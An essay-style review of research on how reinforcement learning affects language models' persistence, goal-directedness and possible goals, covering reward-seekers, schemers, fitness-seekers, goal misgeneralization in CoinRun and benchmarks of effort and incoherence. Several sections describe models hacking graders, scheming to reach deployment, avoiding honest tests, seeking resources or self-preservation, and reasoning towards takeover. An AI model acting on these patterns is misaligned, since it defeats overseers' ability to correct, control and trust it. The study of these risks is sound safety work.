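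Selection also requires the behaviour to appear in some of the model's attempts. With the same factor of 1.5, a behaviour that begins at one attempt in a thousand takes 18 rounds to appear in more than half of attempts, and one that begins at one in a million takes 35. But if the model makes only 10,000 attempts per round, the one-in-a-million behaviour will probably not appear in the early rounds, so it can't be rewarded. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the more general point that exploration determines which policies and motivations are evaluated by the reward. This requirement is unlikely to hold back persistence, since models such as OLMo 3 have imitated persistent reasoners before they receive any reward, but it could matter a great deal for rarer traits.

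A KL penalty would stop the growth in persistence early. Suppose the model controls only whether it persists, and everything else is random. The best policy under the penalty then multiplies the original odds of persistence by e^(0.2/β), where 0.2 is the gap between the success rates. If β is 0.1, the rate of persistence levels off at 45%. Without the penalty, which Ettinger and colleagues removed for OLMo 3, it keeps growing towards 100%.

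### Routines that work on many tasks

When solving algebra problems, it helps to divide a problem into parts, check results, go back after a wrong turn and try again. These methods also help with repairing software or tracking down a document, and none of them is tied to a particular goal. A model that learned them as one general routine could apply it to whatever goal a prompt contained. The model would then be more goal-directed on all tasks, including ones it had never practised.

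Training might instead produce a separate trick for each kind of task, but varied tasks make the general routine more likely. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a specialised trick by 1.5, but only on its own kind of task, and multiplies the odds of the general routine by 1.2 on every kind. After 20 rounds on a single kind of task, the trick's odds have grown by a factor of about 3,300 and the routine's by 38. If the developer spreads those 20 rounds over 20 kinds of task, each trick's odds have grown by a factor of only 1.5, and the routine's have still grown by 38.

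*Physics of RL* studies this contest in a mathematical toy model. The general pattern is reward-seeking reasoning, in which the model thinks about what will earn reward. It competes with behaviours that get high reward without such thoughts. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over, but enough variety lets it dominate from a very low starting rate. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that a pattern may also win because it improves faster. For example, explicit reasoning about reward might help a model discover effective strategies even if it works badly at first.

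The same comment states that the argument holds only if an update on one kind of task also strengthens the pattern on the others. The routine's factor of 38 assumes complete transfer. With no transfer, the routine grows by a factor of 1.2 on each kind of task and the specialised trick by 1.5, so the trick comes out ahead on all of them.

*Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can route different problems to different strategies seen in the pretraining data, rather than settling on one for all of them. A model could similarly learn to backtrack in algebra but answer history questions directly. The paper also finds that selecting among strategies sometimes contributes more to the gains than improving them. Some of what looks like new determination after training may therefore be a habit that the base model already had and that the trained model uses more often on problems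 where it helps.

### Long tasks with obstacles

Persistence matters more on longer tasks because more steps can fail. Suppose that each step works 90% of the time, and so does a second try at a failed step. An agent that never retries fails the task as soon as one step fails, which has a 10% chance of happening at each step. Retrying each failed step once cuts that chance to 1%, because the same step has to go wrong twice.

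| Steps in the task | Success without retrying | Success with one retry per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 117 |

One round of keeping only the successful attempts would raise the share that retry failed steps from 10% to 43% on 20-step tasks, but would barely change it on one-step tasks. If retries are this useful, developers' shift from mathematics problems to episodes of a hundred commands should have considerably strengthened the pressure towards persistence. But when a step fails because the agent is using the wrong method, repeating the step achieves nothing, and training favours trying a different method.

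A model can also solve more problems by becoming skilled enough that it rarely meets obstacles. Suppose training raises the success rate of each first try and each retry from 90% to 99.5%. An agent that never retries then finishes 90% of its 20-step tasks, and an agent that retries is only 1.1 times as likely to finish, down from 6.7 times. Much of the improvement on benchmarks could come from this kind of skill, without the model pursuing the goal more strongly. Training favours retrying again whenever the developer supplies harder tasks.

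A model's skill at a task and how hard it pursues the goal may grow together. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), a forum note, describes a picture based on the toy model in which the model becomes more skilled at a highly rewarded behaviour and the motivation behind that behaviour grows stronger, at the expense of other motivations the model might have acted on in that context. The two need not grow at the same rate, so telling them apart still requires comparing effort with ability, as Everitt and colleagues did.

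With a length penalty, training could make persistence rarer. If persistent attempts are longer and the penalty takes 0.25 off their reward, their average in the earlier example falls from 0.6 to 0.35, which is below the 0.4 that other attempts earn.

Outcome rewards alone teach a model very little about when to stop. On an impossible task, every honest attempt scores zero, so GRPO treats an attempt abandoned after a minute the same as one that lasted hours. These episodes therefore don't counteract the persistence the model learned on solvable tasks. A flaw in the check makes the problem worse, because only attempts that exploit the flaw earn a reward. A developer can correct for this by rewarding the model for accurately reporting that the task cannot be done.

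### Access, resources and staying switched on

An agent will finish more tasks of many kinds if it gets permission to read a folder, reserves more computing time or keeps its session from crashing. If training strengthens behaviour that helps across tasks, it might also strengthen the pursuit of access, computing time and uninterrupted operation. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* predicts, but does not test, that systems which do well across many reinforcement-learning environments will be under "strong instrumental pressures for resource accumulation and self-preservation".

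How strongly training favours seeking extra access depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent can spend its first few steps getting extra access, which raises its success rate from 20% to 60% on tasks that need the access but lowers it from 50% to 45% on other tasks because the steps are wasted. Always seeking access then earns more reward on average than never seeking it if more than about 11% of tasks need it. Seeking access only on the tasks that need it earns more than either policy.

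Training should therefore favour a model that varies its behaviour between tasks it can tell apart, and applies the same habit to tasks it can't. Arghal and colleagues tested a model in a grid, and it sometimes fetched a key even after they had removed the door. A habit that depended only partly on whether there was a door could explain this, without assuming that the model valued keys.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a related distinction about agents that already have goals. Power or resources may be somewhat useful for a wide range of goals without being worth pursuing all things considered. For example, someone who wants money has a weak reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most such people don't. Similarly, the essay argues that protecting their preferences from change might help AI systems get what they prefer, but this isn't enough to show that they will do it.

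Rewarding solved problems can directly encourage a model to avoid interruptions during a task, but not to preserve itself afterwards. A model that prevents a crash halfway through may earn a reward it would otherwise have lost. Once the task has been graded, staying switched on earns nothing more.

### Closed tasks with a check at the end

One commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* objected that developers use reinforcement learning to get correct answers, rather than to accomplish things in the world, so the usual fears do not fully apply. The author agreed that training on real-world tasks would be far more dangerous than training on mathematics, but expected real-world training to become common. Developers have since moved some way in that direction by training agents in sandboxes. There, an agent changes files, runs programs and deals with the consequences, though a check still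 defines success and the episode still ends.

The commenter also pointed out that a user can easily turn a capable model into an agent by telling it to keep pursuing a goal with whatever tools it has. Habits learned on closed tasks could then carry over to open ones, but the evidence so far on whether they generalise this way is mixed.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most badly flawed training environments they could find. The model learned to hack and cheat on benchmarks. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it in a prompt that it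 would be graded and making a grader clearly visible in its environment.

This partly supports the objection, since what the model learned on graded tasks mostly didn't carry over to other tasks. But that offers little protection, because changing the prompt was enough to make the model treat something else as a graded task. Astral Codex Ten contrasts the result with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in general. Both experiments concern misconduct rather than persistence, but together they give reason to doubt both that habits from training stay confined to the tasks where they were learned and that they spread everywhere.

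### Does success require consequentialist planning?

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that even if training produces a persistent, general routine for reaching goals, a takeover would also require Consequentialist Planning. This combines the assumptions that training by default gives a model context-independent, beyond-episode preferences and that the model chooses its outputs because it judges that they will best satisfy those preferences.

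According to the essay, this combination underlies two well-known stories of how training could go wrong. In the deceptive alignment story, a model behaves well in training to further a long-term goal of its own. In the reward maximization story, the model comes to value reward itself and eventually seizes control of its source. A model that wanted only a high score on the current episode would have no obvious reason to attempt a takeover after deployment.

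Success on training tasks doesn't seem to require such lasting preferences. The essay gives the example of a model that has to make sure a user is on time for a meeting next Thursday. It sets reminders and arranges a sensible wake-up time, so its goal concerns something well after the conversation ends. In another episode, the same model investigates a scientific question, and the meeting doesn't affect what it does. The model uses the same standard for choosing actions in both episodes, roughly to carry out the request in a helpful, honest and harmless way, but the outcome it works towards comes from the prompt. The essay treats episode-specific goals as the natural default and holds that assuming anything stronger requires an argument.

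The essay reconstructs one such argument from remarks by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of AI takeover. On this view, effective thinking means searching through possible states of the world and scoring them with some function. A system that scores them coherently acts as if it had a consistent utility function, so building a capable system means giving it preferences about the world. The essay replies that some utility function will fit any behaviour after the fact. The argument works only if the system internally maximizes one fixed function, and competent behaviour alone does not establish that.

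Another argument for expecting lasting goals is that a goal with no time limit may be easier for a network to represent than the same goal restricted to the current episode, so training might produce the unrestricted version first. The essay responds by comparing a helpful model with a deceptive one. Both have to form local goals from prompts and represent what behaviour training rewards. The deceptive model also needs a lasting goal and some way of detecting when it could safely act on it. These additions don't improve its score, so the essay argues that training would tend to select against them as a competing priority.

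That last step is too strong. In the worked example, a trait with no effect on success stayed at 10%. By the same reasoning, a lasting preference that never changed what a model did in training would not lower its reward, so selection would not remove it. The preference could even spread if it happened to occur alongside a useful trait. But selection for solved problems does not explain how such a preference would become common in the first place, and it seems fair to require a separate argument for that, as the essay does.

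The essay leaves open the possibility that the incentives would change if companies deployed models in the economy and kept training them on the results of their work. It considers whether this could produce patterns that seek influence and maintain the same aims over longer periods. With such training, reward might depend on what a model did weeks earlier for a different user, so an aim that lasted from one task to the next could start to improve its score.

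## What would such a model's goals be?

Rewarding a model for solving problems can make it pursue goals more strongly without determining which goals it pursues. A habit of retrying failed steps is as useful to a model trying to please its grader as to one trying to help its user. Researchers have suggested four main candidates for the goals of a model trained this way.

One possible goal is the task in the prompt. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* treats this as the natural default, where the model takes its goal from each request and so has a different goal in the next conversation.

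Another possible goal is reward, or whatever the model expects its grader to approve of. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Redwood Research, an organisation that works on the risks of misaligned AI, describes a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", which chooses whatever actions lead to higher reward in the current episode.

A model might also have a long-term goal of its own. It would then perform well in training because this helps it reach deployment, where it can act on the goal. Redwood Research calls such a model a schemer.

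The model might also have no single goal. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a network. The network would then have a collection of routines that particular situations trigger, such as grabbing rubbish when it comes into view. Redwood Research calls such a collection a kludge.

The spreadsheet agent could fit any of these descriptions. In a training version of its task, the agent must find last year's total, and a program checks its answer against a total on file.

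| What the model pursues | Why it keeps looking for the total | What it reports if it learns that the total on file is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The task in the prompt | The user asked for it | The correct total |
| Reward | A matching answer scores 1 | The total on file |
| A long-term goal of its own | A high score helps it reach deployment | The total on file, at least while it expects a grade |
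| No single goal | The situation sets off its habits of searching and retrying | Whichever total its habits produce |

As long as the total on file is correct, all four models give the same answer and earn the same reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

A much simpler system shows how this ambiguity can matter. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. An agent trying to get the coin and an agent trying to go right would therefore have had the same training record.

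The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. If it had died or got stuck, its capabilities would have failed to generalize instead.

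An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have scored slightly higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Going right" is itself an interpretation. The agent might have been heading for the tall wall behind the coin, and Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments before favouring the simpler description. Their formal definition asks whether any goal helps to explain what the agent did. It compares

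p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

where τ is the agent's path through the test level, R is a possible reward function, d is a possible policy with no objective, and η gives the probability of each before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward and p_agt is, on average, larger than p_dev. This is close to Dennett's test for attributing desires.

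Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a substitute goal, such as going right, when it is easier to learn than the intended one, such as reaching the coin. The substitute may be easier because it depends on simpler features or gives the agent more frequent signs of progress. An agent can tell at every step whether it is moving right, but it reaches a coin only once per level.

A useful means can also become a goal. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extras.

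Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. So the training levels don't have to cover every case, but somebody has to notice that "get the coin" and "go right" are different goals and add levels that separate them.

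### The behavioural selection model

Redwood Research's behavioural selection model applies similar reasoning to a model's motivations. It traces a chain of causes in which an agent edits some code, the tests pass, and the grader gives a reward. The training update then strengthens whatever motivation produced the edit, so that motivation has more influence on what the model does in deployment, which has further consequences in the world. A motivation is "fit" if it causes behaviour that leads to this influence in deployment, whatever the motivation is about.

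Three kinds of motivation can be maximally fit. A model may aim at influence in deployment or at something just before it in the causal chain, such as reward. It may, like a schemer, aim at a consequence of influence and pursue reward as a means to it. Or it may have a mixture of motivations aimed at earlier links in the chain, such as passing tests and writing tidy code, which together produce the same behaviour. If all three earn equal reward, the covariance in the Price equation is zero, and selection gives no reason to expect one over another.

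If several kinds of goal would do equally well in training, simplicity might decide which one the model develops. A single goal that applies everywhere is simpler than a mixture, just as a general routine is simpler than a set of specialised tricks. This favours reward-seekers and schemers over kludges. However, a schemer also has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal. Because that reasoning never improves its behaviour in training, Redwood Research suggests that it might gradually disappear, leaving a model that simply seeks reward.

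Selection alone would not remove this reasoning, just as it would not remove lasting preferences that never affect the score. But other updates might overwrite it, or a penalty on the size of the network's parameters might weaken it.

A model's earlier training could also determine its goals. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that when two policies earned equal reward, a language model's earlier training affected which one reinforcement learning strengthened.

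The tie also depends on the training tasks, because a flawed check favours pleasing the grader over doing the task. Suppose a model solves half its tasks honestly, and 5% of the tasks have a check it could fool every time. Attempts aimed at the task succeed 50% of the time, and those aimed at the grader's approval succeed 52.5% of the time. If the developer keeps only the successful attempts in each round, the odds of approval-seeking grow by a factor of 1.05 per round, and its share would rise from 1% to half in about 95 rounds. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly attributes a tendency to seek apparent success mainly to how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

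Reliable checks do not create an equal pressure against seeking reward. Moving the coin made going right earn less, but no task can make accurately pursuing reward earn less than pursuing something else. When the grader rewards honest work, an approval-seeking model can do honest work. It earns less only if it misjudges the grader, for instance by trying a trick that the grader catches.

Developers can instead try to ensure that a model with honest motivations gets as much reward as one that seeks approval. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt tells the model to exploit flaws in the check, so a model that simply follows instructions gets the extra reward too. Redwood Research says this can help bring well-behaved motivations close to maximum fitness, and it considers it far from certain that reward-seeking or anything like it will emerge.

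### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research argues that the reasons for expecting a model to seek reward apply equally to other links near reward in the chain. It calls models that seek reward or any of these other links fitness-seekers. Alex Mallen, who developed the idea, writes that misbehaviour in current systems is somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

One variant cares only about the credit for its current action. In basic reinforcement learning, an action at step t gets credit for its return,

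G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the return is the same at every step, and this model behaves exactly like one that seeks reward for the whole episode. The two can come apart when rewards arrive along the way, because rewards from earlier steps no longer count. Redwood Research thinks that a model with such a narrow concern might be less dangerous, since taking over in a single action would be almost impossible. It doesn't take much comfort from this, because actions might still cooperate with one another.

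Another variant, the influence-seeker, wants to shape what the deployed model does, even if that means getting less reward. Details of the training algorithm could favour it. Under clipping, for example, reward above some point no longer makes an action more likely, so a model that sacrifices other things for a very high reward gains no extra influence by doing so.

What Redwood Research calls an honest test would distinguish a reward-seeker from an influence-seeker. Developers put the model in an isolated container and truthfully offer it full control of its own reward. A reward-seeker that believes them gives itself the maximum reward, even if it expects them to stop using it afterwards. An influence-seeker declines the offer to avoid being caught. Training until no model accepted the offer might therefore produce an influence-seeker, a schemer, or a reward-seeker that had learned not to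 believe such offers.

GRPO might favour a model that wants to beat the other attempts at the same prompt. In a group of eight, a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 if one other answer is also correct, but +2.65 if it is the only one. Redwood Research lists wanting to beat the other attempts as a possible motivation, but expects real models to have a mixture of motivations rather than fit any of these clear-cut types.

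### Turner's objection

Turner argues that "the model seeks reward" does not follow from "training selects for reward". He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably take the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. In his example, an agent puts rubbish in a bin and a person presses a button to reward it. The agent is processing information about rubbish when the reward arrives, so the update strengthens that processing. If the agent later discovers what the button does, it has no particular motive to press it, and it has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press the button again and it would collect less rubbish.

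He also points out that training selects for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people generally don't aim for it.

The tie in this second argument also appears in the behavioural selection model. Turner and Redwood Research agree that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. They also agree that writing the expected answers directly into a program to pass its tests is not, by itself, reward-seeking. A model might do it from habit.

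Redwood Research and Turner disagree about how likely reward-seeking is. Redwood Research gives it a fairly good chance because seeking reward is one simple goal that works on every task. Turner expected reward to be at most a secondary motivation, though he granted in 2022 that training on a broad mix of tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward across many of them.

Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, has since withdrawn his argument that reward-seeking would need to begin early in training, before an agent had learned anything about reward. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the outset. They also learn the stereotype that clever AI systems always try to get reward, and might come to act it out. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

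He still predicts that it won't emerge from standard reinforcement learning. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task in more than 70% of clear choices, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself. The model must not have been trained on examples of such behaviour or told to maximize reward.

A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, the forum version of this update, takes a position in between. He thinks models like o3 want to "solve the task", but that their idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, and can include tampering with the tests. He doubts that o3 would take over its reward circuit if it could. TurnTrout, discussing OpenAI's reasoning models, also accepts that such models optimize for things like passing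 the tests.

Redwood Research's definition of a reward-seeker includes models that aim to perform well by the training criteria, so part of the dispute is about how literally to take the word "reward". The distinction still matters because a model that aims to pass tests gains nothing by overwriting its reward when there are no tests to pass, whereas a model that aims for the reward itself does.

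### Do short episodes produce short-term goals?

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, gave a reason to doubt that training produces long-term ambitions on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. Speaking for himself, he said that developers might run reinforcement learning on episodes of "a week or a month at most", but not a year. By default, he therefore expects a model that takes any opportunity to get a high score by the end of the episode. Taking over the world makes sense only as a step towards a goal with a much longer horizon.

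Shah calls it plausible that a model which learned to deceive on short tasks would also deceive on long ones. He works on preventing this, but sees no convincing argument that it will happen by default.

He is right about what the reward directly encourages, since nothing that happens after grading can affect the update. But although short episodes remove a pressure towards long-term goals, they don't necessarily create a pressure against them. If no episode lasts longer than a week, "score well this week" and "score well for as long as possible" may lead to the same behaviour in training, as different goals did in the coin game.

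The episode length that a model assumes once it is in use also matters. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a single conversation. A model that expects a grade after building one piece of software has little chance of taking over before the grade arrives. A model that treats its whole deployment as one episode has far more time, and might see a takeover as a way to secure a high score.

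Redwood Research adds that a weak long-term goal could become stronger when a model reflects on what it wants. A goal about the distant future gives the model more reason to influence its future motivations than a desire for immediate reward does. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes how such a goal might appear in a single running copy of the model, by chance or because somebody gave it an unusually ambitious task, and then spread to other copies through shared memory.

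These replies explain how a long-term goal could take over once a model had one. They give less reason to expect a model to have one, which is what Shah asks for.

### Could a model revise its goals?

A model trained to reason might also reason about why it does what it does. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes a hypothetical future agent that is sorting product reviews. When it finishes, it asks why it was sorting them and recalls that it was trying to judge the product because a user asked it to. Usually the agent then hands over its results, but it might go on to ask why it does what users ask. Checking that each step serves a larger purpose is useful on long tasks, and according to the essay, no sharp line would keep the agent from checking the user's request in the same way.

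The model might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful in the way its makers intended. It might also decide that it had only ever acted on the text earlier in its context, and that it could write that text itself. Or it might ask what being harmless would mean if it ran the world, and conclude that it should force people to be safe. The essay compares this with testing a system far outside its training conditions, except that the model creates the new conditions by imagining them.

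One answer is that training ingrains instruction-following too deeply for a model to abandon its assigned task for another goal. A model that drops the task halfway through will fail it, so reinforcement learning discourages changing goals. Following the prompt also helps on every kind of task, and training seems to strengthen such habits more than tricks that help on only some tasks.

The essay replies that training discourages a behaviour only while it still occurs. Once a model has almost stopped abandoning the user's goal, GRPO has nothing left to discourage. The tendency would then be just weak enough not to appear in training, and might return in an unfamiliar situation. The same training rewards a model for rethinking its subgoals and working out what a user really meant, which is close to the reasoning that developers would want to prevent.

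Developers could deliberately provoke such reasoning during training and teach the model to avoid it. According to the essay, this might work, but developers probably wouldn't be thorough enough. As of September 2025, its author had found no experiment that directly studied the effects of a model reasoning about its goals. Experiments could also investigate how firmly training fixes instruction-following, but neither side of this exchange has run any yet.

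Reflection could also make goals more stable. An agent that notices its goals competing for time has a reason to rank them and to protect the most important ones from change. This would be good if the agent still understood its goal as following instructions. But according to the essay, the agent would probably examine which goals really matter before protecting any of them. If training had produced only a bundle of habits, the agent would find no top-level goal, and the essay suggests that it might try to create one by combining the habits.

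## Do reasoning models pursue given goals more fully and more consistently?

A model can pursue the goals people give it with more or less effort and consistency. No published study seems to measure how reinforcement learning changes a model's effort while controlling for its ability. Researchers have studied consistency more closely, but mostly by checking whether a model makes the same mistakes each time, which is only loosely related to whether it pursues the same goal each time.

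### Effort compared with ability

Everitt and colleagues score goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R_model] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random])

where E[R_model] is the average return the model gets on a task, E[R_random] is the average return from acting at random, and E[R_full] is the average return the model would get by using its abilities in full. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67. A weaker model that could reach only 16 cm, and does, scores 1.

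Everitt and colleagues object that earlier approaches, including a measure MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, often equate goal-directedness with task performance. By that standard, the weaker of two models would count as less goal-directed.

The hard part is estimating what a model could do at full effort. The researchers test each ability a task needs separately. For the two-block tower, they ask the model to estimate the height of a single block from noisy readings, with no limit on the number of readings, and record its errors. A simulation then adds errors drawn from this record to the true heights of the blocks, picks the two that appear tallest, and calculates the height of the tower they would make. The average over 10,000 simulated towers is the estimate of E[R_full].

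The two-block tower mainly tests how carefully a model gathers information. In a second task, the model knows all the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which takes effort because there are many possible combinations. In a third task, the model also has to build those towers, while the environment replaces about a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task requires the model to measure, plan and build.

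In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, then went ahead without them and built worse towers than it could have.

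The scores also separated effort from skill, as the researchers intended. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to a given plan, but it did no better than the other models when it had to make the plan first, so its score was lower than theirs. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, this ranking also matched their behaviour in a separate test of persistence, where a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through construction and the model could rebuild it or give up.

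Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it stayed far below what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, so conversation length was not the main cause of the shortfall.

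The study does not directly compare reasoning models with other models. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models, but these often generated the environment's replies themselves instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult. No follow-up seems to have scored reasoning models this way.

A follow-up would have to deal with a weakness in the measure, which assumes that a model makes close to a full effort on the short tests of ability. Suppose the tower height predicted from a model's short tests is 17 cm before training and 18 cm after, while the towers it actually builds are 16 cm and 16.5 cm. If a random tower is 15 cm, the model scores 0.5 both times. The score would be the same even if training had made the model try harder on both the short tests and the full task.

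The score also accounts for only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A low score may therefore reflect a reasonable compromise between the user's goal and the developer's.

### Stopping early and carrying on

Long agent tasks give more recent evidence about effort, but this evidence does not adjust for ability. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) tested agents on creating whole software repositories and recorded how 104 attempts by each model ended. It counted an attempt as an early stop if the agent declared the job finished after fewer than 100 turns.

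| Model | Stopped early | Never declared the job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% |

*NL2Repo-Bench* attributes Qwen's early stops to its reasoning, which may make the model confident too soon. But GPT-5, which is also a reasoning model, usually failed by setting up part of the project and then waiting for a user to tell it whether to proceed. Waiting is a failure on this benchmark because there is no user to answer, but it would often be good behaviour at work. Whether a model was trained to reason is therefore a poor predictor of when it will stop.

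*BABA-Bench* (2026) gives agents long patient-advocacy cases and allows them 150 actions for each. Most incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped before using all its actions. Only 3% of the early finishes contained no work at all, and agents often reported that a case was complete when it wasn't. *BABA-Bench* finds that the main problem was that agents couldn't work out how to solve the cases, rather than a lack of effort. Two of the models could usually carry out a safe plan when they didn't have to find it themselves.

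The benchmark also compares the same models at different reasoning settings. Gemini Flash met the strictest standard in 29.8% of cases at the higher setting but only 10.6% at the lower one. Muse Spark's share dropped from 44.0% to 17.0%. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning helps a model complete the tasks it is given. But a model that reasons less is also worse at working out how to complete a task, so these results don't show that reasoning makes a model try harder.

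Persistence can also mean continuing to think about a problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares people with six open-weight reasoning models on visual puzzles, intuitive problems and relational reasoning, with DeepSeek-V3 as a baseline that doesn't use long reasoning. Earlier work had found that reasoning models write longer chains of thought on problems that take people longer. The paper points out that this pattern could hide a difference in persistence, because people may quickly give up on some of the problems they find hardest, while a model writes at length and still gets them wrong.

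A long wrong answer is weak evidence of determination, though, because the model may not have noticed that it was stuck. The extra writing may also achieve little, since the paper cites work by Vankov and colleagues in which more reasoning effort hardly changed accuracy on five of six tasks. Together with the agent benchmarks, this suggests that a model can be very persistent within one chain of thought and still stop early when a task requires many separate actions.

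### Splitting error into bias and variance

A model asked the same question thirty times may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to study how advanced systems are likely to fail. They reasoned that a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make consistent mistakes, while a "hot mess" should make inconsistent ones.

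The name comes from a 2023 conjecture by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent things behave less coherently. In his small survey, one group ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to see less coherence in those the first group ranked as more intelligent.

Hägele and colleagues replaced these subjective rankings with a standard statistical split:

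Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error over a set of questions. It ranges from 0, when all of the model's mistakes are consistent, to 1, when none of them are.

For a multiple-choice question, one version of the split treats each answer as a list of 0s with a single 1 and takes squared differences. If A is correct, it gives these values.

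| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% A, 70% B | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 70% A, 10% each of B, C and D | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The error-incoherence of 0.90 in the last row may be surprising, because every wrong answer is B. The measure compares each answer with the model's average over all its answers, right and wrong, rather than comparing the wrong answers with one another. When all the wrong answers to a question are the same, error-incoherence equals the share of attempts that are correct.

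The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched on, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions such as whether they would mind being disconnected. They also worked as coding agents on SWE-bench, where a model has to fix a bug in real software and unit tests check the fix. The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question or task.

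### Reasoning length, size and repeated attempts

The most robust finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found this in every setting when they sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. On coding tasks, error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions. In an extreme case, when asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers in almost every sample.

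The results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models, showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, so the pattern isn't specific to models trained to reason. Meta's Llama 3 models did not show this rise.

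Reasoning budgets, the settings that control how much a model thinks, had the opposite effect from naturally long reasoning. A larger budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chances to go back and correct its mistakes.

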